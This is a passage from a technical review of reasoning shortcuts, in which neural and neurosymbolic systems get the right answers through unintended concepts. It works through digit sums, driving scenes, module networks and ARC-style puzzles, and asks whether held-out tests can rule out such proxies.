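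The limit on concept error becomes weaker as k grows, and the number of examples needed to guarantee a concept error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^k. For two digits (k = 2), halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many examples. If the rule is ambiguous, there may be no limit. For example, the XOR reader that flips every bit has an outcome error of zero and a concept error of 100%.

The guarantee also depends on which combinations occur in training. A system that uses an unambiguous rule and reads each digit separately still has 59 shortcuts if it trains only on 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, because neither sum pairs a digit with itself.

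### Learning the rule as well

Many systems learn the task rule along with the concepts, and Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory to them. If β* is the correct rule and β the learned one, training now requires only that

β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in S.

An error in the concepts can then cancel an error in the rule. In one of their examples, a system must decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The system could reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but it gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, even though every digit appeared in both positions in training.

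Bortolotti and colleagues used an extended version of countrss to compare the number of shortcuts with a fixed rule and with a learned one. With four possible digits, they found 63 shortcuts for the fixed rule and about 111,000 for the learned rule. (Their text gives the digits as 0 to 4, but the figure of 63 matches the four digits 0 to 3. A single reader can take each even digit for either even digit and each odd digit for either odd one, in 16 ways. It can also exchange even and odd, in another 16 ways. Allowing the two positions to change places doubles the total to 64, including the intended reading.)

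Most of that difference comes from counting two rules as different when they disagree only about concept values that the extractor never produces. Without these duplicates, the learned rule has about 127 shortcuts, roughly twice as many as the fixed one. The gap widens with more digits. With eight, the learned rule has about 4.2 million shortcuts without duplicates, compared with 262,000 for the fixed rule.

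### Renamings and proxies

A system that learns its own rule can also use its own symbols. It might use the symbol "7" for handwritten threes and "3" for sevens, and learn an addition rule that fits. Nothing in its training determines which symbol belongs to which digit, so it would be odd to call this a mistake.

Bortolotti and colleagues allow for this in their definition of the intended concepts. They require that

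α(g) = ψ(π(g)) and β(c) = β*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

Here π may change the order of the concepts, and ψ may replace each concept's values one-to-one, independently of the other concepts. The learned rule undoes both changes and then applies the correct rule. The concepts of such a system are *intended up to renaming*. Combining the two equations gives β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every combination, whether or not it occurred in training.

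Adding two digits has no shortcuts under this definition if a single network reads each digit separately and training includes every pair. If the network used the same symbol for 3 and 4, the system would have to give 3 + 0 and 4 + 0 the same answer. It therefore needs ten different symbols, and the training answers then determine the rule for every pair of symbols. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that when there are no shortcuts in this sense, every optimal system has the intended concepts, up to renaming, under the same condition on hedging as before.

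The definition applies only to systems that represent each concept in a separate place, where an observer can compare its value with the true one. Most neural networks don't do this, and Bortolotti and colleagues leave such networks to future work.

Some of the earlier shortcuts are renamings. Flipping both bits does not change their XOR, so a system that flips both has the intended concepts up to renaming. The same is true of a system that swaps the two bits, or swaps and flips them. The other 12 XOR shortcuts give two different inputs the same values.

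The 26 driving shortcuts fall into three groups. The table shows one example of each, with the extractor's "pedestrian" value before its "red light" value.

| In the street | Intended | Renamed | Merged | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | off, off | off, off | off, off | off, off |
| Pedestrian only | on, off | off, on | off, on | on, on |
| Red light only | off, on | on, off | off, on | off, on |
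| Both | on, on | on, on | off, on | on, off |

Of the shortcuts, only the swap just renames the concepts. In 21 others, the extractor merges combinations that the designers wanted to keep apart, as with the "pedestrian or red light" proxy in the table. The remaining four keep all the information but scramble it. In the last column, for example, the "red light" value is on when there is a pedestrian or a red light but not both. Someone who knew the code could work out what was in the street from both values together, but the "red light" value on its own is still a proxy, and renaming it would not make it mean "red light".

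Whether a renaming is harmless depends on how people use the concepts. The swap makes no difference to the car's own decisions, but Marconato and colleagues describe what could happen if engineers reused its extractor in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The extractor would label a pedestrian in the road as a red light, so the ambulance would drive on.

If the engineers knew that the system had learned both concepts correctly but might have swapped their names, they could check using one labelled picture of a pedestrian without a red light. Swapping the names would not fix the merged extractor, which gives the same values for a pedestrian as for a red light.

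## Where high accuracy has hidden a proxy

The number of shortcuts that fit a training set does not tell us how often real systems learn them. To find out, researchers take data in which every concept already has a label, keep those labels out of training, and use them only to score what the system learned. Most of them report an F1 score. For the digit 3, precision P is the share of images read as 3 that really show a 3, and recall R is the share of real 3s that the system reads as 3. Then

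F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The average over all concepts, or over all answers, gives one score between 0% and 100%.

### The same digits under two questions

Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) trained several systems on pairs of handwritten digits in two tasks, changing little except the question. In one task the systems learned from the sum of the two digits, and in the other only from whether that sum was odd. Every system read each digit separately. One system, DeepProbLog, was given the correct task rule and applied it using probabilities, while the others had to learn the rule along with the digits. Before scoring, the researchers matched each system's symbols to the digits as well as they could, so that using different names for the digits would not count as an error. The table gives F1 scores in percent for five of their six systems.

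| System | Sum: answers | Sum: digits | Odd or even: answers | Odd or even: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98 | 99 | 99 | 43 |
| Concept bottleneck | 98 | 99 | 90 | 9 |
| Self-explaining network | 97 | 80 | 99 | 49 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 94 | 7 |
| Same, with probabilities | 91 | 92 | 99 | 7 |

Four of the five systems learned the digits well with only sums as labels. On the odd-or-even task, none of them reached 50% accuracy on the digits, although their answers to the task were about as accurate as they had been for sums.

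The two scores of 7% reveal the proxy. Both systems had learned "odd" and "even", which is all the task required. Suppose a system uses one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd ones. Each symbol has a recall of 100% for the digit it is matched with, but a precision of only about 20%, because five digits share it. The F1 is then 33% for two digits and 0% for the other eight, which averages 6.7%. Both systems did use only about two of their ten symbols.

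The gap also appeared on computer-generated images of simple objects, which a logical formula sorted into three classes. Three systems scored 99% on the classes and between 19% and 25% on the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues reported only systems that fitted the training data well, so these figures do not show how often a trained system fits the data that well.

In one case, testing on new combinations exposed the problem. The researchers trained a concept bottleneck on the odd-or-even task without any pairs that had an even digit before an odd one. As described earlier, a system can get all the remaining pairs right by subtracting one parity from the other. The network scored 99% on the kinds of pair it was trained on and 1% on the withheld kind. Since the withheld pairs all have an odd sum, it must have answered "even" almost every time.

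### Digits that keep the same company

Training a system on sums does not guarantee that it identifies the right digits either. Marconato and colleagues (2023) trained systems on 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight made up of even digits and eight of odd digits. In a separate experiment, they used only three pairs and trained on the sum, the product or both.

All the systems had the correct rule and read each digit separately. Besides DeepProbLog, the researchers tested two methods that penalise a network for breaking the rule. Semantic loss measures violations with probabilities, and logic tensor networks use a logic in which statements can be partly true. Each cell of the table shows the F1 score for answers, followed by the F1 score for digits.

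| Training signal | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs, sum | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| 3 pairs, sum | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| 3 pairs, product | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| 3 pairs, sum and product | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

A system that guessed at random among ten digits would score about 10%. Scores near zero are probably lower because one misreading can force others. Suppose 4 + 8 is in the training set and a system reads every 4 as a 3. To get 12, it has to read every 8 as a 9. To keep the other sums right, it then has to misread every digit that occurs in a sum with 8, and so on through the whole group of digits linked by training sums.

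Training on sums and products together removed the problem without any digit labels, but training on products alone did not. The averages in the products-only row make the results look better than they were, because the systems using semantic loss or logic tensor networks always misread one of the digits.

The network's design also affects whether it learns a shortcut. When Marconato and colleagues trained on all 100 pairs but let one network read both digits at once, 83% to 100% of the runs with near-perfect answers had learned a shortcut, depending on the method, but none had when the network read the digits separately. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) describes a smaller test with three bits, in which DeepProbLog learned the wrong bits even with an added penalty for failing to reconstruct the input.

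### Five architectures and the driving data

These tasks are small, and most of the systems above use similar methods. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks for testing a wider range of systems, and tried five architectures on three tasks. One was the task with 16 pairs of digits. In another, the system had to decide whether several pictures of coloured shapes followed the same pattern. In the third, the system was shown computer-generated traffic scenes and had to choose among actions such as "stop" and "turn left". The table again gives F1 scores for answers and concepts.

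| System | Digit sums | Shape patterns | Traffic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 |
| Logic tensor networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 |
| Concept bottleneck, a few concepts labelled | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 |
| Ordinary network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 |
| Network built on CLIP, a pretrained image model | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 |

The clearest cases of a hidden proxy in the table are DeepProbLog on digit sums and the CLIP network on shape patterns, which gave nearly perfect answers despite very poor concepts. Not every low concept score indicates a hidden proxy, since an ordinary network that scores 57% on sums is visibly bad at the task. The CLIP result also needs some caution, because the last two systems in the table have no separate place for each concept, and the researchers had to extract the concepts from internal activity with a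 method that can add noise.

The concept bottleneck had the best concepts on all three tasks but the worst answers on two of them, so anyone choosing between these systems by their answers would usually have rejected it.

The researchers also used the traffic scenes to test the ambulance example from the previous section, in which the vehicle may cross a red light in an emergency. DeepProbLog's score for actions fell from 80% to 62%, and that of logic tensor networks fell from 82% to 72%. Such drops would be expected of systems that confuse red lights with pedestrians. But the concept bottleneck's score also fell, from 60% to 45%, even though its concepts were better, so poor concepts may not be the whole explanation.

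rsbench cannot show how common proxies are in general, because its designers chose tasks that they knew to have shortcuts. Real driving images are better evidence. BDD-OIA, the driving task with 21 concepts and four actions mentioned earlier, has about 16,000 labelled dashcam images for training. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on it in several ways.

| Training | Actions (F1, %) | Concepts (F1, %) |
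|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, with a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels alone | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The 39.4% should be compared with the roughly 60% that the system reached with concept labels, since the images are difficult and nobody reached 100%. The labels are also imperfect: in many images where turning left was correct, the annotators had marked as absent the concepts needed to justify the turn. But the images and annotators probably don't explain the gap of about 20 points, because they were the same in every row. For some actions, the system trained only on action labels gave every scene the same concept values.

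Accuracy on actions was slightly higher with the worse concepts. An engineer who chose the system with the most accurate actions would have chosen one that often misidentified what it saw. However, 71% is not high accuracy for a car, so BDD-OIA is a weaker example of *hidden* failure than the digit tasks.

### Modules that did not do their named jobs

Some systems have named parts that seem to make their reasoning visible. A *neural module network* translates a sentence or question into a short program, and each step is a small network named after its job. To check "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the "find" module should locate the dogs and the "filter" module should keep the black ones. The program then counts both groups and checks whether the numbers are equal. Training usually corrects only the final answer.

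*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules did these jobs. The researchers collected human annotations of what each module should have produced, for 536 examples with pictures and 215 with text. In the picture examples, a module gives each candidate box a probability of containing its target. The researchers counted a box as chosen if its probability was above one half, and as correct if it overlapped enough with a box an annotator had drawn. They gave the picture network the correct program for each sentence, so a bad translation could not explain any failure.

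Modules trained only on final answers did not perform their intended steps on either pictures or text. In one example, the network correctly rejected the claim that all the dogs were black, but its "find" module had missed one of the dogs, although a person reading the program would have expected it to list them all. Subramanian and colleagues explain that "find" had taken over some of the work intended for "filter".

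Whether a module learns its intended function depends partly on what the modules around it can do. If the counting module has access to the picture, it can learn to find and filter the dogs itself, and the modules before it get little useful correction. If it can only add up the probabilities it receives, a wrong count leads to corrections in "find" and "filter". But a module that only adds probabilities counts poorly, because twenty boxes with a 5% chance each of containing a dog add up to one dog.

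Leaving out a step causes a similar problem. The question about the longest touchdown in a football report needs one module to find the touchdowns and another to pick the longest. Without the second module, the "find" module has to return only the longest touchdown for the answer to be right, so its name becomes misleading. Subramanian and colleagues made the modules much more faithful to their intended roles, with little loss of accuracy, by changing their design and training some of them on intermediate outputs. Good answers therefore did not depend on the original modules' unintended division of labour.

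### Puzzles with more than one rule

Researchers can ask a language model to state a rule, even though it has no modules named after concepts. This is useful for puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a simpler set of these puzzles, organised around concepts such as "inside and outside". The example grids serve as training cases, and more than one rule may fit them.

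In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these problems to three models and asked for both the new grid and the rule. They sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect. When four annotators independently sorted a sample of 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average. The table shows results for models that received the grids as numbers and could run Python code, and for people, who saw pictures.

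| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

Many unintended rules relied on the format, in which the numbers from 0 to 9 stood for colours and their order was supposed to mean nothing. In both examples of one puzzle about "above and below", the colour that should spread happened to have the larger number, so o3 looked for the colour with the largest number and spread it upwards over the other. People looking at pictures could not have made this mistake, so the comparison between people and models may partly reflect what each group saw.

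Another puzzle showed overlapping shapes, and the intended concept was the shape at the bottom of the pile. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. Covered shapes have cells missing, so both descriptions matched the same shape in the examples, and they would have done so in the puzzle's other test grids too. More accuracy tests from that puzzle would therefore not have revealed the proxy.

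The figure for people is uncertain because about 19% of their rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended, the human share of unintended rules would have been about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap between people and o3 could be smaller than the gap in the table.

A model's stated rule may also differ from whatever produced its grid. Beger and colleagues checked this and found that rule and grid matched in over 90% of cases. The check catches rules that would have given a different grid, but it cannot distinguish between rules that give the same grid, as in the puzzle with the pile of shapes. On a subset of 48 problems, each model's rule fell into the same category in all three attempts only about 55% of the time, though the overall share of rules in each category was stable.

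Low accuracy can also be misleading. When the models received pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the problems but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The figures for Gemini were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects in slightly the wrong place, so accuracy alone would have understated their grasp of the concepts.

AI systems have since scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles, and ARC-AGI-2, its harder successor. These scores measure how often a system produces the correct grid, whether or not it used the intended rule. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments suggesting that models rely too heavily on the number codes in these benchmarks as well, but they did not test the newer systems.

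In a later study, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) looked at consistency instead of stated rules. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tried them on models whose weights are public. The best model solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Unintended rules could explain this gap, since a wrong rule may fit one new grid by luck but is less likely to fit ten. Errors in applying the right rule could also explain it. A model that always found the right rule and applied it correctly nine times out of ten would solve all ten grids in only 35% of the puzzles.

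Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles' example grids. It fully solved 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle and 58% with 24. This is some evidence that three examples often fit too many possible rules, at least for a network with no other training.

### When a proxy gets through

Nearly all the training experiments that produced proxies left the intermediate step unscored. But so did the experiments in which systems learned digits correctly from their sums, so leaving that step unscored is not enough to produce a proxy.

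Sometimes the task treats different concept values alike, as the odd-or-even question does with 7 and 9. More pairs of digits would not force a system to tell them apart, but a different question can. This is why the systems did much better when they had to give the sum.

In other cases, the intended concept and the proxy can give different answers, but they agree in every available example. The bottom shape in a pile need not fill the smallest share of its box, and the colour that should spread need not have the larger number. A new arrangement can reveal the proxy without any change to the question, but only if the two cues give different answers in it. The extra test grids for the pile of shapes were new, but the two cues still agreed in them.

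## Whether a passed test rules out the proxies

Suppose a system that learned only from outcomes gets every withheld combination right, and its designers conclude that it has the concept they intended. They are relying on four premises:

1. Every proxy that fits the training data gives a wrong outcome on some new combination.
2. For each of these proxies, the test contains such a combination.
3. The score reflects the system's own handling of the test combinations.
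4. The concept that the system used in the test is the one it will use later.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, because a system that relied on a proxy would have failed. The premise about the score is false when withheld pairs leak into the training data or when pretraining has covered them, as happened with CLEVR-CoGenT and SCAN. The other three premises can be false even when nothing is wrong with the score.

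### Choosing the test combinations

The network described earlier reads each handwritten digit separately and trains on two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Of the 60 readings of the four digits that fit both sums, 59 are wrong. Because all four digits are familiar from training, any other pair of them is a fair held-out combination.

Suppose the testers withhold 5 + 3 = 8 and the network gets it right. Only six readings fit all three sums.

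| Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Reads 5 as | Answer to 4 + 2 | Answer to 5 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

One withheld sum rules out 54 of the 59 wrong readings. Adding 4 + 2 to the test would rule out none of the remaining five, because they all give the right answer for it. Adding 5 + 2 instead would leave only the intended reading.

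The difference arises because the errors cancel in some sums but not in others. Each wrong reading in the table shifts 5 and 2 in one direction and 4 and 3 by the same amount in the other. A sum stays right if it contains one digit from each group, as in 4 + 5, 3 + 2, 5 + 3 and 4 + 2. In 5 + 2, both digits shift the same way, so the error doubles. Four new sums take one digit from each training pair: 5 + 3, 5 + 2, 4 + 3 and 4 + 2. Testers who picked two of these at random would be left with six readings a third of the time and one reading otherwise.

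Much larger tests can have the same weakness. Suppose every pair in training and in the test consists of an even digit and an odd one. A network could read each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower, swapping 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. It would still get every sum right, because the two errors cancel. Testers could hold out any number of these pairs without detecting the problem. A single pair of even digits would reveal it, since the network would output 8 for 2 + 4.

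### Drawing the test at random

Testers who cannot try every withheld combination usually try a sample. If a system gives the wrong outcome at a rate e, the chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − e)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n cases without an error, testers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 cases and 0.3% after 1,000.

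A proxy that is rarely wrong can easily pass the test. If it fails on one case in a hundred, a sample of 100 cases will include no failures 37% of the time. It takes about 300 cases to bring this down to 5%.

The cases also have to be independent trials of the ability being tested. A thousand pictures of blue tables count as only one trial of whether a system can combine a familiar colour with a familiar shape, because they all show the same pair. Suppose a system perfectly handled 29 withheld pairs, the number used with CLEVR-HOPE. If the testers had picked those pairs at random, they could be 95% confident that the system would fail on less than about 10% of such pairs, however many pictures of each they had shown it.

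More fundamentally, the bound applies to outcomes. The network that exchanges even and odd digits makes no outcome errors on sums of one even and one odd digit, and a perfect score on a million such sums would be accurate evidence of that.

### Proxies that survive every combination

Better test items help only against proxies that give a wrong outcome somewhere. For many tasks, some proxies never do.

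Suppose a system learns XOR from three of the four inputs and the testers withhold (1, 1). An extractor that sees both bits can map each training input to either of the two inputs that have the correct outcome, and it can map the withheld input to any of the four. So 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 remappings fit the training data. A correct outcome on (1, 1) leaves 16 of them, one of which is the intended remapping. The other 15 also give the correct outcome on all four inputs, so testing more combinations can't rule them out.

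The table compares this with two similar cases.

| Task | Withheld | Fit the training data | Left after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, any extractor | (1, 1) | 32 | 16 |
| XOR, one reader for both bits | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Driving, any extractor | Pedestrian and red light together | 36 | 27 |

If a network uses one reader for both bits, passing the test is no evidence about whether it reads the bits correctly or flips them all. Any such network that fits the three training inputs does one or the other, and either way it gets the withheld input right.

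In the driving task, the test rules out the nine remappings that mistake a street with both a pedestrian and a red light for an empty one. This is useful, but that mistake is a failure to recombine. The remapping that swaps pedestrians and red lights still passes the test, and so does the extractor whose "red light" value responds to either a pedestrian or a red light.

If all 36 driving remappings are equally likely before the test, a pass raises the probability of the intended one from 1 in 36 to 1 in 27, and the probability of the swap rises by the same amount. In the digit example, the probability of the intended reading rises from 1 in 60 to 1 in 6 after 5 + 3, and to certainty after 5 + 2. How much a pass raises the probability of the intended reading therefore depends on the task rule as well as on the combinations the testers withheld.

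### Testing with a different rule

Changing the rule can expose a proxy that passes the test on every combination. Marconato and colleagues' ambulance rule lets the vehicle pass red lights in an emergency. The decision in an emergency therefore depends only on the extractor's "pedestrian" value, and the swapped system gets it wrong.

Suppose a system gives the right decision in all four kinds of scene, both normally and in an emergency. Of the 27 remappings that satisfy the normal rule, only four also satisfy the emergency rule. All four detect pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present. A third rule that depended only on red lights, such as counting how many the car had met, would rule out all but the intended remapping.

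Changing the rule is therefore a much stronger test than withholding a combination, at least in this example. The results of changing the rule can still be hard to interpret. In the simulated traffic scenes described earlier, the ambulance rule also hurt a system with better concepts.

The test is also harder to run than it first appears. To mark it, someone must know the right decision for each image in an emergency, which is to stop exactly when there is a pedestrian. The answer key therefore lists the images that contain pedestrians. The designers avoided needing these labels by training on outcomes, although a test needs far fewer of them than training would. The test also requires a system that lets engineers replace its rule without changing its extractor. An ordinary network that goes straight from image to decision has no such rule.

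Marconato and colleagues describe two other situations in which a system's concepts later matter in a way they did not during the original test. In one, engineers train the car further so that it also stops for stop signs. Its "red light" value responds to the wrong things, and the extractor may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same. In the other, engineers use a program to try to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians. The proof can only refer to the extractor's "pedestrian" value. If that value responds to red lights, the proof may be valid without showing what the car does around people.

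Further training can also change a correct concept, so even a test that established that the concept was correct would do so only for the version of the system tested.

### Cues that accompany the concept

Sometimes the testers need new kinds of scene before any rule can separate the concept from its proxy. The animal test of sameness described earlier is an example. Some animals passed it, as Vegner and colleagues report, by responding to the *entropy* of the display:

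H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of items of type i. Two identical items have an entropy of 0 and two different items have an entropy of 1. These values do not depend on what the items are. An animal that has learned to respond to entropy can therefore transfer its skill to colours and shapes it has never seen, and it will pass any number of tests with new pairs. Among pairs, "zero entropy" and "the same" apply to exactly the same displays.

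Larger displays can show whether an animal is judging sameness or responding to entropy. Sixteen identical items have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. If fifteen are identical and one is odd, the entropy is only 0.34. Anyone who understands the question will say that these items are not all the same, but an animal that responds to entropy should treat them almost like sixteen identical items.

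A held-out combination test varies only the parts its designers have thought of. Test cases made of pairs had the same limitation, which became clear only when someone thought of entropy. If designers describe pictures by colour and shape, they will withhold combinations of colour and shape, and they will not notice a cue that accompanies one of the shapes in every colour.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that such rivals always exist. In a common version of his example, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

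A learner could have a similar concept that applies to pedestrians until the end of next year and to red lights afterwards. It would pass every test that anyone ran before then, including tests with a changed rule. The concept seems absurd because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that whether a definition needs a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (green and blue exchanged) would need to mention a date to define "green".

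Goodman's own solution was that people rightly prefer terms with a long record of successful predictions, such as "green". That may describe human practice well, but a newly trained network has no such record. A more useful reply is that a network that receives only a photograph cannot use a concept that depends on the date unless the photograph reveals the date. It could still use a concept that depends on the type of camera, and the cars might get new cameras next year. Testers who know what information the network receives can therefore dismiss some of these rivals.

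### Limiting the rivals

Certification is always relative to a stated class of candidates, so designers can make it easier by building a system that allows fewer candidates. For example, the single digit reader described earlier has no shortcuts if it gets the sum right for every pair.

Without that restriction, even perfect accuracy at addition doesn't show that a network has learned the intended digit concepts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that a network could assign the values 8 and 2 to every pair of digits that sums to 10. To do this for pairs it had not been trained on, it would presumably have to learn something about the individual digits, but it would still label a 7 and a 3 as an 8 and a 2.

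Wiedemer and colleagues limit the rivals in a different way, by fixing how the model combines its parts. In the simplest case, it adds the images of two figures:

f(z₁, z₂) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂).

Here φ₁ turns the description of the first figure into an image, and φ₂ does the same for the second. Suppose each training image varies only one figure and leaves the other in its basic form. These images show how each function's output changes with its figure, which is enough to predict every new combination.

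They do not fully determine the two functions, though. Adding a constant to φ₁ and subtracting it from φ₂ leaves every image unchanged. Wiedemer and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the model's functions are correct for at least one training case. Without such an assumption, the same ambiguity can affect concepts. Suppose a system has separate readers for the left and right digits, where the left digits run from 0 to 8 and the right digits from 1 to 9. The left reader could be one too high and the right reader one too low, and every sum would still be correct.

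When figures can overlap, the training images must also show enough of each one, not just include it. If two figures are always in nearly the same place, part of the one at the back is never visible, so the data don't determine what the model should draw there.

If the theorem's assumptions hold, every model that fits the training images is also right on all new combinations, so a held-out test is useful only as a check on those assumptions. If a model that fits the training images fails the test, at least one assumption is false, but passing would not show that the model's parts are the intended ones.

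Limiting the rivals works only if the designers know that their system belongs to the restricted class. That is easier to ensure when the inputs are separate pictures of digits than when the input is a dashcam image.

Using several task rules also reduces the number of rivals, and it requires no assumptions about what the network is capable of. The network that exchanges even and odd digits answers incorrectly when asked which of 2 and 3 is greater. Products can also expose it, but only for some pairs of digits. It gets 2 × 3 right, because it multiplies 3 by 2, but it gives 12 for 2 × 5.

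### Searching for a surviving proxy

For some systems, testers can use a computer to look for surviving proxies. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the task rules as constraints on the values that a system can assign to its concepts. Their procedure checks that the intended assignment satisfies the constraints, excludes it, and uses a solver to search for another that does. If none exists, the constraints determine the concepts.

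Takemura and colleagues apply the procedure to constraints from training, but testers could also add the combinations from a planned test to those constraints. Given the sums 4 + 5, 3 + 2, 5 + 3 and 4 + 2, the solver would return the five wrong readings from the earlier table. The testers would then know, before running the test, that a pass could not show that the system had learned the intended digits, and that they should include 5 + 2 in the test.

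A quicker check, which only tests whether exchanging any two values leaves the constraints satisfied, can miss other assignments that fit, as Takemura and colleagues show. In their example, three images must receive values that go up by one each time, with 0 coming after 2. The intended values are 0, 1 and 2. Exchanging any two of them breaks the pattern, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also fit.

The researchers tried the full procedure on eight tasks, five of which appear below. The "one-to-one" column counts only assignments in which no two concepts share a value. The last column gives the number of concepts whose values they had to fix by hand, using a simple step-by-step method, before only the intended assignment remained.

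| Task | Concepts to assign | Wrong assignments | One-to-one only | Values fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even or odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Shape patterns (simplified) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA driving | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |

In the second row, the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network could get them all right while reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. The one-to-one condition excludes this misreading because it turns both 2 and 4 into 3. The theory behind the procedure assumes that condition, so finding no proxies under it does not rule out systems that merge two concepts, such as the car whose "red light" value also responds to pedestrians. The procedure can also run without the condition, and it would then find such systems.

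Fixing a value by hand amounts to giving the system a concept label. One or two labels were enough for the digit tasks, but the driving task needed 21, one for every concept. The driving figures may be too pessimistic because Takemura and colleagues used only a handful of artificial examples for the tasks without digits. A full training set would add constraints and could leave fewer alternatives. The solver stopped counting alternatives at 10,000.

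No known method can always prove quickly that no other assignment exists, although a rival is quick to check once found. In these experiments, the search took at most about half a second. A greater limitation is that the procedure needs explicit task rules, so it cannot be applied to a network that learns its own rules and representations.

Takemura and colleagues also ask whether the surviving assignments are relabellings of one another, and their definition applies a single relabelling to all the concepts at once. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) criticises this definition because it suits digits but not objects described by colour, shape, material and size, since these attributes have different sets of values. Xu padded the sets to equal length so that the definition could be applied to a benchmark of such objects. Under the single relabelling, 90.91% of the pairs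 of solutions could not be explained as relabellings. When each attribute had its own relabelling, the figure was 0%.

This objection raises doubts about the one-to-one column for BDD-OIA because, as Xu notes, the condition has no natural meaning when there are about twenty concepts, each either on or off. The objection does not affect the basic search for another assignment.

### Which surviving proxies networks learn

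Training may seldom or never produce a proxy that a test doesn't rule out. Xu trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits and looked for cases in which they reached the right answer from the wrong digits. Xu found 94 such cases in 40,000 evaluations, and in all of them the answer was a product equal to zero. When one digit is 0, the network can misread the other without changing the product. The networks' design also allowed them to reach twelve other answers from misread digits, but none of the 94 cases involved those answers.

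To confirm that zero was responsible, Xu changed the rule so that 7 played its role, and all the errors moved to 7. Most of them were probably ordinary misreadings that the rule happened to hide. Given how often the networks misread each digit, chance alone would produce about 6.2 hidden errors per training run, compared with the 9.4 observed.

Most of the available proxies were harmless in this experiment because no network used them, but in the earlier three-bit experiment every system learned a shortcut. A list of surviving proxies shows which ones remain possible. To estimate how likely a network is to have learned each one, testers need evidence about what networks of that design tend to learn on similar tasks.

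### Structure from success on new combinations

If a system can recombine its parts only when its internal states have a particular form, then success on new combinations would reveal something about those states. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that this holds for a common type of image model, which turns each image into a vector. A simple readout then decides each concept's value from weighted sums of the vector's elements.

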